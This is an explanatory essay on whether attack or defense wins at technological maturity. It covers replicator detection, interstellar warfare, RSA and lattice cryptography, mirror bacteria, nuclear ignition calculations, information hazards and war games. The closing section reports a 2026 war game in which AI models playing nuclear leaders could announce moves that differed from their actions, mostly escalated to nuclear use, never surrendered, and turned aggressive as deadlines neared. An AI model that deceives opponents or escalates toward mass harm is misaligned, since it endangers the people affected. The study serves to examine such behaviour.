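t = E / (4πR²εσT⁴ − P)

E is the heat released in that doubling, R is Earth's radius, P is the power absorbed from the sun, and ε and σ are constants that describe how well a surface radiates. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of replicators would release 100 megajoules. If the replicators warmed the planet by only about 4°C, the last doubling would then take about 20 months. Faster replicators would produce more heat and be easier to notice. Freitas concluded that in every scenario he examined, anyone who kept watch could detect the replicators early enough to respond.

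The result depends heavily on the 100 megajoules. Drexler estimated that nearly reversible chemistry might in theory get by with 0.1. Freitas's figures for the last doubling, converted from seconds, show the difference:

| Heat released per kilogram built | Time if Earth warms by about 4°C | Time if the surface reaches 100°C |
|---|---|---|
| 100 MJ | 19 months | 12 days |
| 10 MJ | 2 months | 28 hours |
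| 1 MJ | 6 days | 3 hours |
| 0.1 MJ | 14 hours | 17 minutes |

Freitas set the lowest figure aside because no known design came near it and the first machines would probably be wasteful. This is reasonable for the early decades of nanotechnology. At technological maturity, though, attackers would have the most efficient design possible, so the reassuring 20-month figure does not apply to the balance between attack and defense at that stage.

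Efficient replicators would also be harder to detect. Freitas calculated that existing instruments could detect replicators on the seabed once they reached 20 million kilograms, less than a billionth of the ocean's carbon supply. If they gave off a thousandth as much heat per kilogram, the same instruments could detect them only at a thousand times that mass, or about a millionth of the carbon. At one doubling every 1,000 seconds, they could then use up the rest of the carbon in twenty more doublings, or less than six hours, if nothing else slowed them down. Defenders would therefore need countermeasures already in place. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a later book by Freitas and Ralph Merkle, concludes that these should be feasible but would take significant effort to develop and deploy.

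This kind of defense affects the choice of architecture. Satellites can look for unexplained heat without watching what anyone does at home, and several independent powers could each run their own. It is less clear that those powers could act on a warning within hours if the replicators were on someone else's territory.

### A war between galaxies

*Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, a November 2025 essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, applies the same kind of reasoning to a war between two technologically mature civilizations, one in the Milky Way and one in Andromeda, about 2.5 million light-years away. Each controls roughly the energy of its whole galaxy. Millidge assumes that known physics holds, so there is no faster-than-light travel, no wormholes and no time travel. Wiblin, who retold the analysis for the careers organization 80,000 Hours in 2026, calls it remarkable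 how much we can likely predict this far in advance.

Of the three classes of weapon Millidge considers, the laser is the most frightening. Collectors around millions of stars might send about 10³⁵ watts at a single target. Overcoming the gravity that holds Earth together takes about 2 × 10³² joules, so the beam could blow the planet apart in about two milliseconds. (Millidge and Wiblin both give a figure in microseconds, but the error doesn't affect the argument.) The target would get no warning, because the first light to arrive is the attack. But an attacker 2.5 million light-years away sees the target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to get there. Stars and planets move predictably enough to be hit after five million years, but a habitat that changes course at random does not.

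Projectiles traveling close to the speed of light solve the aiming problem because they can carry sensors and steer toward a target as they approach. But they arrive after the light from their launch. At 90% of the speed of light, a defender who saw the launch would have about 280,000 years of warning. The defender would also only need to push a projectile slightly off course so that it misses, rather than destroy it.

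An attacker can shorten the warning by sending projectiles faster. At 99.9% of the speed of light, the warning falls to about 2,500 years, roughly a hundredth of the earlier figure, while the energy of each projectile rises only about 17-fold. The defender's lead in time is therefore less secure than the earlier figure suggests, although 2,500 years is still a long time for a defender who is ready.

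Invasion ships are the weakest option because they must slow down. A ship traveling at 90% of the speed of light, with an exhaust speed a tenth that of light, would need to start braking with about 2.5 million kilograms for each kilogram that arrives. Its exhaust would also point toward the defenders, warning them of the attack. A magnetic sail could brake against the thin gas between the stars without using fuel, but Millidge expects this to be visible as well. Any ships that survived would then face defenders with all their industry nearby.

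In Millidge's account, a prepared defender gives up fixed infrastructure wherever possible. It takes hydrogen out of its stars and distributes it among billions of habitats on changing orbits. It hides spare sensors and factories, covers its galaxy with defensive lasers, and maintains the means to retaliate. It also hunts down self-replicating probes before they can build an army. Millidge concludes that conquering such a civilization would take far more resources than it would yield. A careless or young civilization could still lose everything in a surprise attack, and one that hated its neighbor enough might attack anyway.

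### Checking the laser

Light spreads out as it travels. If an emitter of diameter D sends light of wavelength λ over a distance L, the radius of the spot it makes is at best about:

r = 1.22 λL / D

Millidge describes emitters thousands of kilometers across and targets a few hundred kilometers in size. If an emitter 3,000 kilometers wide used infrared light with a wavelength of one micrometer, its beam would form a spot with a radius of about 10 million kilometers after traveling 2.5 million light-years (2.4 × 10²² meters). That radius is 25 times the distance from Earth to the moon. Shrinking it to 300 kilometers would require either an emitter with a width about 0.6 times the distance from Earth to the sun or a much shorter wavelength, in the X-ray range.

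A later passage implies the same thing. Millidge says that a telescope array would have to be about 100 astronomical units across to make out a one-kilometer region in Andromeda. The same formula applies to seeing and aiming, so a 300-kilometer spot would need an aperture about a third of an astronomical unit across, or 50 million kilometers. The remaining difference comes from the choice of wavelength.

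An anonymous web page, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, also notes this error but overcorrects. It puts the required aperture at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ meters, but its own formula gives about 10¹¹ meters for a 300-kilometer spot. A civilization that can enclose a star could plausibly build a 10¹¹-meter aperture.

Fixed targets such as planets are still vulnerable despite the focusing error. If many 3,000-kilometer emitters sent the whole output of one sun-like star into the larger spot, the light there would be roughly a thousand times as intense as sunlight on Earth.

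Moving targets are safe mainly because the attacker can't predict where they will be, however well the beam is focused. Suppose a habitat changes its velocity by one kilometer per second just after giving off the light the attacker will use to aim. Ignoring the pull of nearby stars, five million years later it could be anywhere within about 17 light-years of where the attacker expected it. If the attacker spread the full 10³⁵ watts over a disk of that radius, each square meter would receive about 1.3 watts, roughly a thousandth of what sunlight delivers on Earth. The change of velocity takes only half a megajoule per kilogram, before losses in the engine.

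The correction also hurts attackers more than defenders, because defenders fire at much closer targets. At one light-hour, the same 3,000-kilometer emitter could focus its beam to a spot less than half a meter in radius.

The anonymous critique also objects that deflecting a projectile takes far more than a nudge. It estimates that pushing a billion-kilogram projectile sideways at 25 meters per second would take 10²⁰ joules. But at 90% of the speed of light, that projectile carries about 10²⁶ joules, so by the critique's own figure, deflecting it takes about a millionth of the energy needed to launch it. Splitting the projectile into fragments doesn't change this ratio, because both energies are proportional to mass, but it does multiply the number of objects the defender must find and hit.

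Detection therefore matters more than energy, because even a defense that takes little energy can't stop a projectile that defenders miss. Millidge gives good reasons to think a dark object moving at such speeds would stand out, especially once it reached the dust around a galaxy, but doesn't estimate what share of projectiles would get through. Anyone improving on the essay should start with that estimate. The error in the laser calculation doesn't overturn the essay's conclusion, which rests mainly on distance, random movement and good sensors.

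### What the galaxy calculation leaves out

The largest burden of defense may be the output a civilization gives up in peacetime. The most efficient structures in space may be too large to dodge projectiles. If so, a cautious civilization can never use them and must spread itself out, even though distance slows communication and limits how fast a large mind can think. If caution reduced what a civilization could produce from its galaxy by a fifth, that loss would be permanent, whether or not anyone ever attacked. Comparing the energy of projectiles with the energy of defensive lasers leaves out this loss.

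A larger gap concerns which weapons are possible. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (Stone, 2025) lists dangers that might destroy a civilization spread over a whole galaxy. One is vacuum decay, which could happen if empty space is not in its most stable state. If someone concentrated enough energy to tip one small region into that state, the change would spread at the speed of light and tear apart all matter in its path. Another is strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself on contact.

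Stone guesses that there is a 50% chance that vacuum decay is possible, and thinks it would certainly be fatal. Stone gives strange matter a 20% chance of being possible and, if it is, an 80% chance of being fatal. Particle decay, time travel, changes to the constants of nature and collisions with other universes each get a 10% chance of being possible, and Stone expects all of them to be fatal except time travel, which gets 50%. If these six are independent, the chance that at least one is both possible and fatal is about 71%. That number deserves little weight because it rests on guesses. But most of it comes from vacuum decay, and Stone expects progress in particle physics to show eventually whether that is possible, so physicists might settle one of the most important items on the list without testing the weapon.

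Stone also doubts that the list is even half complete, and argues that small chances would accumulate across many independent star systems. If 100 million systems each had a one-in-a-billion chance per century of triggering such a disaster, the total risk would be about 10% per century and 63% over a thousand years. Stone proposes putting an extremely effective system of governance in place before anyone settles other stars.

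This and Millidge's argument mostly answer different questions, though they seem to conflict. In February 2026 Stone wrote that physics can probably tell us that defense has the advantage in war between spacefaring civilizations, though not how large the advantage is, and still gave a 20% to 70% chance that the galaxy-ending dangers are real. Conquering a galaxy could be hopeless even if destroying it is easy, because a conqueror has to cross the distance and win, while someone who wants to end everything might be able to do it from home. The case for central authority has always depended on attackers who want to destroy rather than conquer.

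We can also learn little from this result about one crowded planet. Earth has none of the defender's advantages in Millidge's war. Its inhabitants cannot scatter, attackers may live next door to their targets, and everyone breathes the same air. Millidge finds the balance much closer even between neighboring star systems, and Wiblin stresses that a species is most vulnerable while it lives on a single planet. Writers disagree about which side has the advantage in Earth orbit. Inkstick's *With Starlink, Ukraine Is Making Space a Defensive Domain* argues that networks of thousands of satellites are shifting the balance toward defense, while others think that orbit favors whoever strikes first because there is nowhere to hide.

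Pluralism might therefore be safe between distant settlements but not within any one of them. A study could report a separate answer for each scale, and humanity will need the answer for a single planet first.

For Earth, researchers would have to look for limits that favor defense as distance does between galaxies. Physical barriers, such as clean indoor air, are one candidate. Researchers could calculate how clean the air would have to be to stop airborne diseases in general, in how many buildings, and at what cost, though the result wouldn't apply to pathogens that spread through food or insects.

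### Where mathematics gave the answer early

Cryptographers have had more success than engineers at judging attacks that nobody could yet carry out. RSA, a system that protects much of the internet's traffic, relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy while recovering them from the product appears to be very hard. A longer key costs the user a little more work and the attacker vastly more. The best published method for ordinary computers, the number field sieve, takes roughly this many steps to factor a number N:

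exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

The user's work grows roughly as the cube of the key's length. Setting both to 1 for a key of 896 bits gives:

| Key length | User's work | Attacker's work |
|---|---|---|
| 896 bits | 1 | 1 |
| 1,024 bits | 1.5 | 30 |
| 2,048 bits | 12 | 35 billion |
| 4,096 bits | 96 | 3 × 10²² |

This is a far better position than defenders have almost anywhere else, and people could work it out on paper. They could also work out its greatest known weakness on paper. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer, a machine that exploits the behavior of matter at very small scales, could factor large numbers efficiently, although nobody had such a computer at the time.

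Shor's algorithm turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, we can divide successive powers of 7 by 15 and keep the remainders. These are 7, 4, 13, 1, and then they repeat, so the pattern has length 4. Half of 4 is 2, so the next step is to raise 7 to the power of 2, which gives 49. The largest number that divides both 15 and 48 (one less than 49) is 3, and the largest that divides both 15 and 50 (one more) is 5, which gives the factors 3 and 5. For a number of 600 digits, an ordinary computer would take far too long to find the length of the pattern. A quantum computer can find it in a number of steps that grows only as a modest power of the number of digits, so using a longer number as an encryption key no longer adds much protection.

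*Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks the evidence, lists 21 as the largest number factored on quantum hardware with Shor's method. It also cites a 2025 estimate that a machine with fewer than a million imperfect quantum bits could break a 2,048-bit RSA key. NIST, the US standards agency, published its first replacements in 2024 and plans to discourage the old methods after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. A theorem thus gave defenders decades to design, test and install replacements. Few other fields have had such a warning, though defenders have not used all of that time well, and an enemy can record encrypted messages now to read later.

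The warning was possible because mathematicians can define a quantum computer exactly and prove what it would do, whereas nobody can yet define "every possible pathogen" as exactly.

Shor proved that an efficient quantum attack on RSA exists. Nobody has proved that efficient attacks are impossible against RSA on ordinary computers, or against the systems now replacing it. Cryptographers trust these systems because many capable people have tried to break them and failed. The one-time pad, which combines each piece of the message with a piece of a random key, does have a proof of secrecy. Without the key, the encrypted text reveals nothing about the message except its length. But the key must be as long as the message, and the two sides must share it beforehand and never reuse it. For most purposes, people have preferred more practical systems that are probably secure but have no such proof.

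### Cheaper attacks and better attacks

Several results from late 2026 show how easily people can mistake a drop in the effort an attack takes for a change in the underlying balance between attack and defense. The largest RSA challenge number factored by February 2020 had 829 bits, and that record stood for six years. On September 3, 2026, Eric Lu announced that he had factored one with 862 bits (Cook, 2026, *New RSA number factored*). On September 19, Stephen Weis used Anthropic's AI model Claude to factor one with 896 bits, and published its two prime factors in *RSA-896* (2026).

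AI agents had adapted existing software to run on graphics processors, and Weis used processors that would otherwise have been idle. *Is RSA broken?* sums up the year's records as "faster engineering, not a math break". The attack became cheaper, but the formula for how the required computation grows with key size stayed the same. By that formula, a 1,024-bit key is only about 30 times harder to factor than the one Weis factored, so anyone who still relies on such keys should worry. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the agents have since found ways to make attacks on these keys cheaper still, though keys of 2,048 bits and more remain secure.

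The opposite happened in November, when Anthropic reported a quantum algorithm for problems on the kind of lattice used in some of NIST's new standards. These standards rely on the difficulty of finding certain points in a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, explains that the new attack would need vastly more computation against the actual standards than known attacks, which are themselves far from feasible. But lengthening keys would increase security against quantum computers much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. The result doesn't make anyone's messages less safe today, but it moves the theoretical balance toward attackers.

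The lattice result may be the more important of the two for technological maturity. Security today depends on how much computation an attack requires on today's machines. Over a long enough period, as both sides acquire enormous computers, it depends more on how fast that requirement grows as defenders add protection. A study of the mature balance should therefore record growth rates separately from current requirements, and should not treat a record-breaking attack as evidence about the growth rate.

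Estimated growth rates can be wrong too. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses had always been there, so earlier estimates of the effort needed to attack the affected systems were too high. The weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the companies say they pose no immediate threat to the public, but both companies are moving their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027. A few days before the announcements, CIRG advised combining systems that depend on different mathematics and designing software so that any one of them can be replaced quickly.

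In his essay, Millidge cites the strength of cryptography as a reason to expect defenders to eventually win in cyber conflict as a whole. The mathematics supports a narrower conclusion. Encryption protects a message from someone who lacks the key, but an attacker can often get the key by exploiting a flaw in the software that stores it. Programmers can prove that a program meets its specification, and they have done so for a few small operating systems. But such a proof covers only what the programmers thought to specify, and most of the software that civilization depends on has no proof.

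## Judging a dangerous technology without building it

Researchers who cannot yet rule on every possible attack can still examine one feared technology at a time. A desk study does this from theory and existing data, without building the technology. Since a single attack with no affordable defense is enough for offense-dominance, one sound study could tell us a great deal about the mature balance. The procedure has four steps:

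1. State the mechanism of harm as a chain of claims that must all hold.
2. Find existing evidence for each claim.
3. Look for a defense that would break the chain somewhere.
4. Have opponents attack the conclusion.

### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules of life could exist in a left-handed or a right-handed form, mirror images like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite form of all these molecules. None exists, and evolution could not produce one from ordinary life because it would have to reverse everything at once.

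In December 2024, 38 researchers from ten countries warned against making one. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, summarized the case in the journal *Science*, and many of them also wrote a 299-page technical report. They included immunologists, ecologists and synthetic biologists, and some had long hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves. Most of them doubted at first that the danger was serious. Their argument needs five claims:

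1. Somebody will be able to build a mirror bacterium.
2. It could find enough food outside the laboratory.
3. The immune systems of people, animals and plants would largely fail to stop it.
4. Predators and competitors would not keep it in check in the wild.
5. No countermeasure would work on the scale required.

On feasibility, Adamala and colleagues pointed to steady progress in making mirror molecules and in assembling ordinary cells from nonliving parts. They thought the ability to create mirror life was at least a decade away and would take large investments. Glickstein and colleagues (2026) estimated that it was 10 to 30 years away in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, published by the research institute RAND.

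The claim about food rests on symmetry. A mirror bacterium should behave just like its ordinary counterpart if its food is also mirrored or has no handedness. Many common bacteria can live on food without handedness, and such food is widespread in nature.

The claim about immunity has some experimental support. Immune systems recognize microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, and a reversed molecule often doesn't fit. Experiments have shown that mirror proteins resist being cut into the fragments that immune cells need to examine, and do not reliably provoke antibodies. James Smith, one of the 38, said at a workshop summarized in the US National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) that patients who lack just one important immune pathway often die young. But this evidence comes from isolated molecules and from patients exposed to ordinary microbes. Nobody has observed how an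 immune system responds to a whole mirror bacterium, because that would require making one.

In the wild, viruses that prey on ordinary bacteria would almost certainly be unable to infect mirror bacteria. Adamala and colleagues were less sure about other predators, which they said "may" fail to eat mirror bacteria. They also considered mirror antibiotics, resistant crops and engineered viruses, and judged that nobody could deploy these across the whole biosphere. Hanks, a science journalist, quotes the technical report's similar judgment that there is "little realistic prospect" that releasing mirror viruses would avert the harm.

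A chain of this kind holds only if every claim in it is true. If each of five claims had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chain would have a 33% chance (0.8⁵). If further research cut the chance for any one claim to 10%, the chance for the chain would fall to about 4%. Researchers can therefore make the most progress by looking for the claim that is easiest to refute, and may not need to investigate the others.

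### The attack on the conclusion

The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reported an early objection from David Perrin, a synthetic chemist. He thought the *Science* article exaggerated the danger, though the more careful technical report did not. He wanted more discussion of what immune systems can still do, the complicated set of traits that makes a microbe harmful, and the many existing drugs.

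Others have since suggested specific weaknesses in the claim about immunity. Kamat's slides for the National Academies workshop, *Mirror Image Biology* (2025), listed several defenses that do not depend on handedness, such as the reactive forms of oxygen with which immune cells attack microbes. These should still work, though perhaps more slowly. Another group of scientists proposed in a letter to *Science* that immune systems might recognize the reversed sugars on a mirror bacterium's surface. Defenders could also use drugs whose molecules have no handedness, which should affect a mirror bacterium just as they affect the ordinary one. Wang's talk *Beyond the immune system* (2026) discussed such countermeasures, but the broader worry was the difficulty of protecting farms and ecosystems as well as people.

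How completely the immune system fails matters as much as whether it fails. Other slides from the National Academies workshop contrast complete evasion, which would lead to fatal sepsis, with partial evasion, which might cause chronic illness over many years. Worldwide chronic illness would be terrible, but civilization would have time to respond. The legal scholar Henry Greely took a similar view at a forum described in Stanford FSI's *Health Policy Forum*. He was not convinced that mirror bacteria would end all life, but he was convinced that the risk was large enough to act on.

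The scrutiny has been less independent than a funder might want. The *Science* paper's authors include advisers to the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that requested the National Academies workshop and sponsored the session where Wang spoke. The scrutiny still has some value, since several workshop participants said that important evidence was missing. But anyone commissioning such a study should set aside money at the start for opponents whom the original authors neither choose nor pay.

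John Glass, another of the 38, told *Nature* in 2025 that pretty much everyone agrees that creating mirror life is a very bad idea (Ireland 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). Most of the dispute is about where research should stop. Adamala and colleagues wanted to rule out research aimed at mirror organisms and the production of certain components, such as a full set of mirror genes, but let work on mirror molecules for medicine continue. Two of them, Neal Devaraj and Farren Isaacs, later joined three other scholars in asking for "a clear, practicable line" in *Reconsidering "Mirror Life"*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. One candidate for that line is the mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machine that makes proteins in cells. Some workshop participants thought it might be the right place to stop, while others expected large obstacles between a mirror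 ribosome and a living cell. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* notes that some researchers find calls for a moratorium premature because nobody has established that mirror life is feasible.

Several institutions acted without waiting for agreement. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium in a July 2025 draft, though it cannot enforce one. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, several US funders said they would not fund research aimed at creating mirror life, while Britain's main public funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. In July 2026 the White House approved a policy that bars federal money for mirror-life research and six other kinds of work, as the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 explains in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). No government had passed a law against mirror-life research,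 and the policy did not cover privately funded work.

These decisions did not require certainty. Adamala and colleagues found that mirror bacteria offered few benefits people could not get in other ways, so even a modest chance of catastrophe was a good reason not to make them. The study is strong evidence of a dangerous period ahead, but much weaker evidence about whether attack or defense wins at technological maturity, because the argument that nobody could deploy countermeasures across the biosphere depends heavily on what industry can do in the next few decades. A mature civilization might be able to monitor and treat whole ecosystems, or at least protect people well enough to survive.

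### Two calculations about bombs

Physicists have twice had to predict, without a previous test, how much nuclear fuel would burn in an explosion. In one case, the fuel was the air. During the Second World War, scientists working on the first atomic bomb worried that its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing more heat and setting off a reaction that would burn around the world. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller (1946) set out the case that this would not happen in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (LA-602).

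Konopinski and colleagues compared the rate at which fusing nitrogen would release energy with the rate at which hot air would lose it as radiation. A fire could spread through the atmosphere only if the gains exceeded the losses. Even though they deliberately assumed that nitrogen was far more reactive than anyone had reason to believe, losses exceeded gains at every temperature they considered. The ratio of losses to gains fell to about 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees, but no bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature, and a further kind of energy loss would have widened the margin. They nevertheless called for more work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental foundation. Much larger bombs have since exploded in the atmosphere without igniting it.

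The other calculation concerned Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that the United States tested at Bikini Atoll in March 1954. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but it produced about 15. The fuel contained two forms of lithium, and the designers had treated the more common one as inert. In the explosion, it reacted and produced more fuel for fusion. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

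Both calculations came from Los Alamos, so a difference in talent is an unlikely explanation. The Bravo forecast was a best estimate, which an omitted reaction could make too high or too low. LA-602 was a bound that exaggerated the danger, which left room for mistakes, though it is hard to say how much. Bravo's yield was 2.5 times the forecast. An error of that size in LA-602's energy gains would have exceeded its margin of 1.6, although the exaggerated assumptions provided some protection that this ratio doesn't include. A desk study should therefore report both its margin and the size of past errors in similar calculations.

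### The chance that the argument is wrong

In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explain why a very small calculated risk is hard to believe. Let X be the disaster, and let A mean that the argument about it is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

P(X|A) is the chance of disaster if the argument is sound. This is the figure that scientists usually publish, but people who might die in the disaster need P(X), which also includes the chance that the argument is flawed. Suppose an argument gives a risk of one in a billion, and there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed. The total then depends mostly on how likely the disaster would be if the argument told us nothing:

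| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Total chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |

In the middle row, the total risk is a thousand times the published figure, and a more precise calculation would hardly change it. But a flaw in the argument does not mean that disaster follows, just as an error in a proof that a bridge is safe does not mean that the bridge will fall. The last row shows that a one-in-a-thousand chance of error matters little if there was little reason to expect the disaster in the first place.

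Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws in an argument into mistakes in the theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, and in the calculation. Checking the arithmetic finds only the last kind. Castle Bravo's designers could have repeated every sum correctly and still left out the reaction. A second argument that relies on different facts helps more. If two arguments each have an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But if two teams use the same list of reactions, an omission from that list would affect both their arguments.

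Repeated attacks make the problem worse. Flaws in a study's argument do not average out over many attempts, because every attacker can exploit the same flaw. Suppose a study finds that a defense would hold the total risk from 8,000 attempts in a century to 1%. If there is a 5% chance that the study overlooked a way through, and some attacker would almost certainly find it, the total risk is about 6%.

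A finding of danger can survive much more doubt than a finding of safety. Suppose the case against mirror bacteria implies a 50% chance of catastrophe if somebody releases them. If that case has a 30% chance of being flawed, and the risk would be only 2% if it is, the overall risk is still about 36%. Desk studies can therefore justify avoiding a technology long before they could justify relying on a defense. A careful researcher will usually find it easier to make a strong case that a vulnerability exists than to show that none does, even if the world is safe.

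### Experiments that nature has already done

One way to judge a dangerous experiment without running it is to check whether similar events already happen in nature. Before physicists started the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator near Geneva, some people feared that its collisions might create strange matter, set off vacuum decay or produce a black hole that swallowed Earth. But cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been hitting Earth since it formed without destroying it.

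To compare the two, physicists have to allow for the fact that the LHC smashes moving protons into each other, while a cosmic ray hits something nearly at rest. A cosmic-ray proton needs an energy of about

E = E_c² / (2mc²)

to match a head-on collision with total energy E_c, where mc² is the energy in a proton's mass. The LHC's design energy is 14 trillion electronvolts, so the cosmic ray needs about 10¹⁷ electronvolts, or 15,000 times the energy of a single LHC proton. Such rays are rare but have had billions of years to arrive. CERN, the laboratory that runs the LHC, concluded in a 2008 safety review that nature had already carried out the equivalent of at least 100,000 LHC programs on Earth.

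The comparison is inexact because anything a cosmic ray creates keeps moving very fast and might fly through Earth, while something created at the LHC could be slow enough to stay. In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop such a fast-moving object. If the LHC could make black holes that quickly destroy planets, cosmic rays should have destroyed many of these stars long ago, but astronomers can still see them.

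Using Earth's survival as evidence has a subtler flaw, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom described in *Is a Doomsday Catastrophe Likely?* (2005). Observers can exist only where no such catastrophe has happened. If catastrophes sterilized any given planet once every 100 million years on average, the chance that a planet would escape them for 4.5 billion years would be e⁻⁴⁵, or about three in 10²⁰. But in a large enough universe, a few planets would last that long by luck, and anyone living on them would see the same unbroken record of survival that we do.

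Tegmark and Bostrom avoided this bias by asking when Earth formed. If catastrophes were that frequent, a planet that formed a billion years later than another would be about 22,000 times (e¹⁰) less likely to survive to any given date. Almost all observers would live on planets that formed very early. Earth formed about nine billion years after the Big Bang, when many other planets already existed. From Earth's late formation, they calculated with 99.9% confidence that natural catastrophes of this kind strike less than once in a billion years. Accelerators add very little to the collisions that nature produces, so the risk from them must be much smaller.

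This evidence covers only conditions that nature has already produced. It can reassure us about the LHC, but an attacker at technological maturity might concentrate energy in ways that nature never has. The natural evidence on mirror bacteria has the same gap, since evolution could not have made one from ordinary life. A participant at the National Academies workshop suggested looking for traces of mirror organisms in nature, and others warned that studying only the organisms alive today would introduce survivorship bias. Finding none would be weak evidence about whether mirror bacteria could thrive if somebody made them. Natural evidence has been more useful for individual parts of the argument, such as what happens to people born without an immune pathway.

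### When the study itself is dangerous

A careful explanation of how a technology could cause a catastrophe can also help someone cause one. Bostrom uses the term "information hazard" for a risk that arises from the spread of true information. A detailed recipe can create this risk, but so can learning that something is possible or which of many approaches is worth pursuing.

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), by Fabio Urbina and colleagues, describes an experiment with a company's AI software for finding medicines. The software normally avoids toxic molecules, but for a conference on chemical and biological threats, the researchers had it look for them instead. In less than six hours it proposed about 40,000, including a known nerve agent and many that seemed to be new. The researchers made none of them, so nobody knows how many would be as poisonous as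 predicted, and designing a molecule is much easier than making it. They published a general account without the list of molecules. This warned other companies about a danger that many had not considered, but it also revealed to everyone else that the approach might work. Generating more candidates would have added little to the warning, which is a good reason to stop early.

Governments faced a harder choice in 2011, when two laboratories produced bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. A US advisory board first recommended publishing the finding but giving the exact mutations only to people who needed them. After the laboratories revised their papers, the board recommended publishing both. Michael Imperiale, who served on the board, told the National Academies workshop that experts should review such experiments before anyone does them, because few good options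 remain by the time of publication.

The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria chose to do so publicly. The threat was distant, and preventing it depended on persuading scientists and funders around the world, who needed to know about the danger to avoid it. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, an online essay about their paper, makes the same argument. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, consider secrecy infeasible because the materials and skills are available around the world. They also consider it destabilizing because secret work could lead rivals to suspect a weapons program and start their own. Publicity makes less sense when one person could quickly use the information to cause harm and preventing that harm doesn't require a large group to cooperate.

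Secrecy also means that fewer people can find an argument's mistakes, so readers applying the formula of Ord and colleagues should put a higher probability on the argument being flawed. And if researchers withhold their most alarming results, the published literature will make defense look stronger than it is. One compromise is to publish the reasoning in general terms and give the sensitive details to a few independent reviewers, including some who expect the conclusion to be wrong.

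However, no team fully controls whether a discovery is published. If ten teams make the same discovery and each independently has a 10% chance of publishing it, there is a 65% chance that at least one will. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the one most inclined to act decides for everyone. They propose that each member give weight to the others' judgment, even when nobody can compel it to.

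The study also needs a stopping rule, written before the team has any findings. Kalra and colleagues recommend treating work on countermeasures to mirror life as a limited contingency, and Adamala and colleagues would allow it only if it is open and international and produces neither mirror bacteria nor the key components for making them. For a desk study, a reasonable rule would be to stop looking for ways to attack once the team can say whether an affordable defense exists, and to stop immediately if the next step would mainly show how to overcome a practical obstacle. The team could then hand the question to reviewers with the authority to end the project.

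The rule has to be specific. Alta Charo, a law professor who worked on the governance of gene editing, told the workshop that a moratorium with no criteria for ending it is a disguised ban. Vague rules can also stop the wrong research. 虎嗅网 reports that about half of the 40 US projects suspended in 2025 as possibly dangerous involved tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. It also reports that officials halted some studies of antibodies.

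## Simulations, war games and red-team tests

Even a good desk study can miss an attack that nobody on the team thought of. To find surprises, researchers have to run simulations, war games or red-team tests. A simulation computes the consequences of rules that its designers assume. A war game shows how people or AI systems choose when they face an opponent. In a red-team test, a friendly team attacks a real or realistic system to find its weaknesses. Cybersecurity is the natural field for trying these methods, because a test network can run the same programs as a real one.

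### What each method can measure

A simulation could help estimate how clean indoor air would have to be. Let R be the number of people each patient infects when nobody is immune or protected. An outbreak shrinks if defenses prevent more than 1 − 1/R of those infections. That threshold is 67% for R = 3 and 97% for a pathogen with R = 30, which would be more contagious than measles. A detailed simulation could add buildings and travel and estimate how many filters a country needs, but R would still be an input. The result would apply at technological maturity only if the inputs covered the worst pathogen an attacker could design and the best defenses anyone could build. The simulation can't supply those inputs, though it can show which of them matters most.

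The outcome of a war game depends on the players as well as the rules. For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three AI models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in a crisis. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95% of the 21 games, at least one side used nuclear weapons on the battlefield, and no model gave in. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but three-quarters of those with a deadline, because it became far more aggressive as time ran out.

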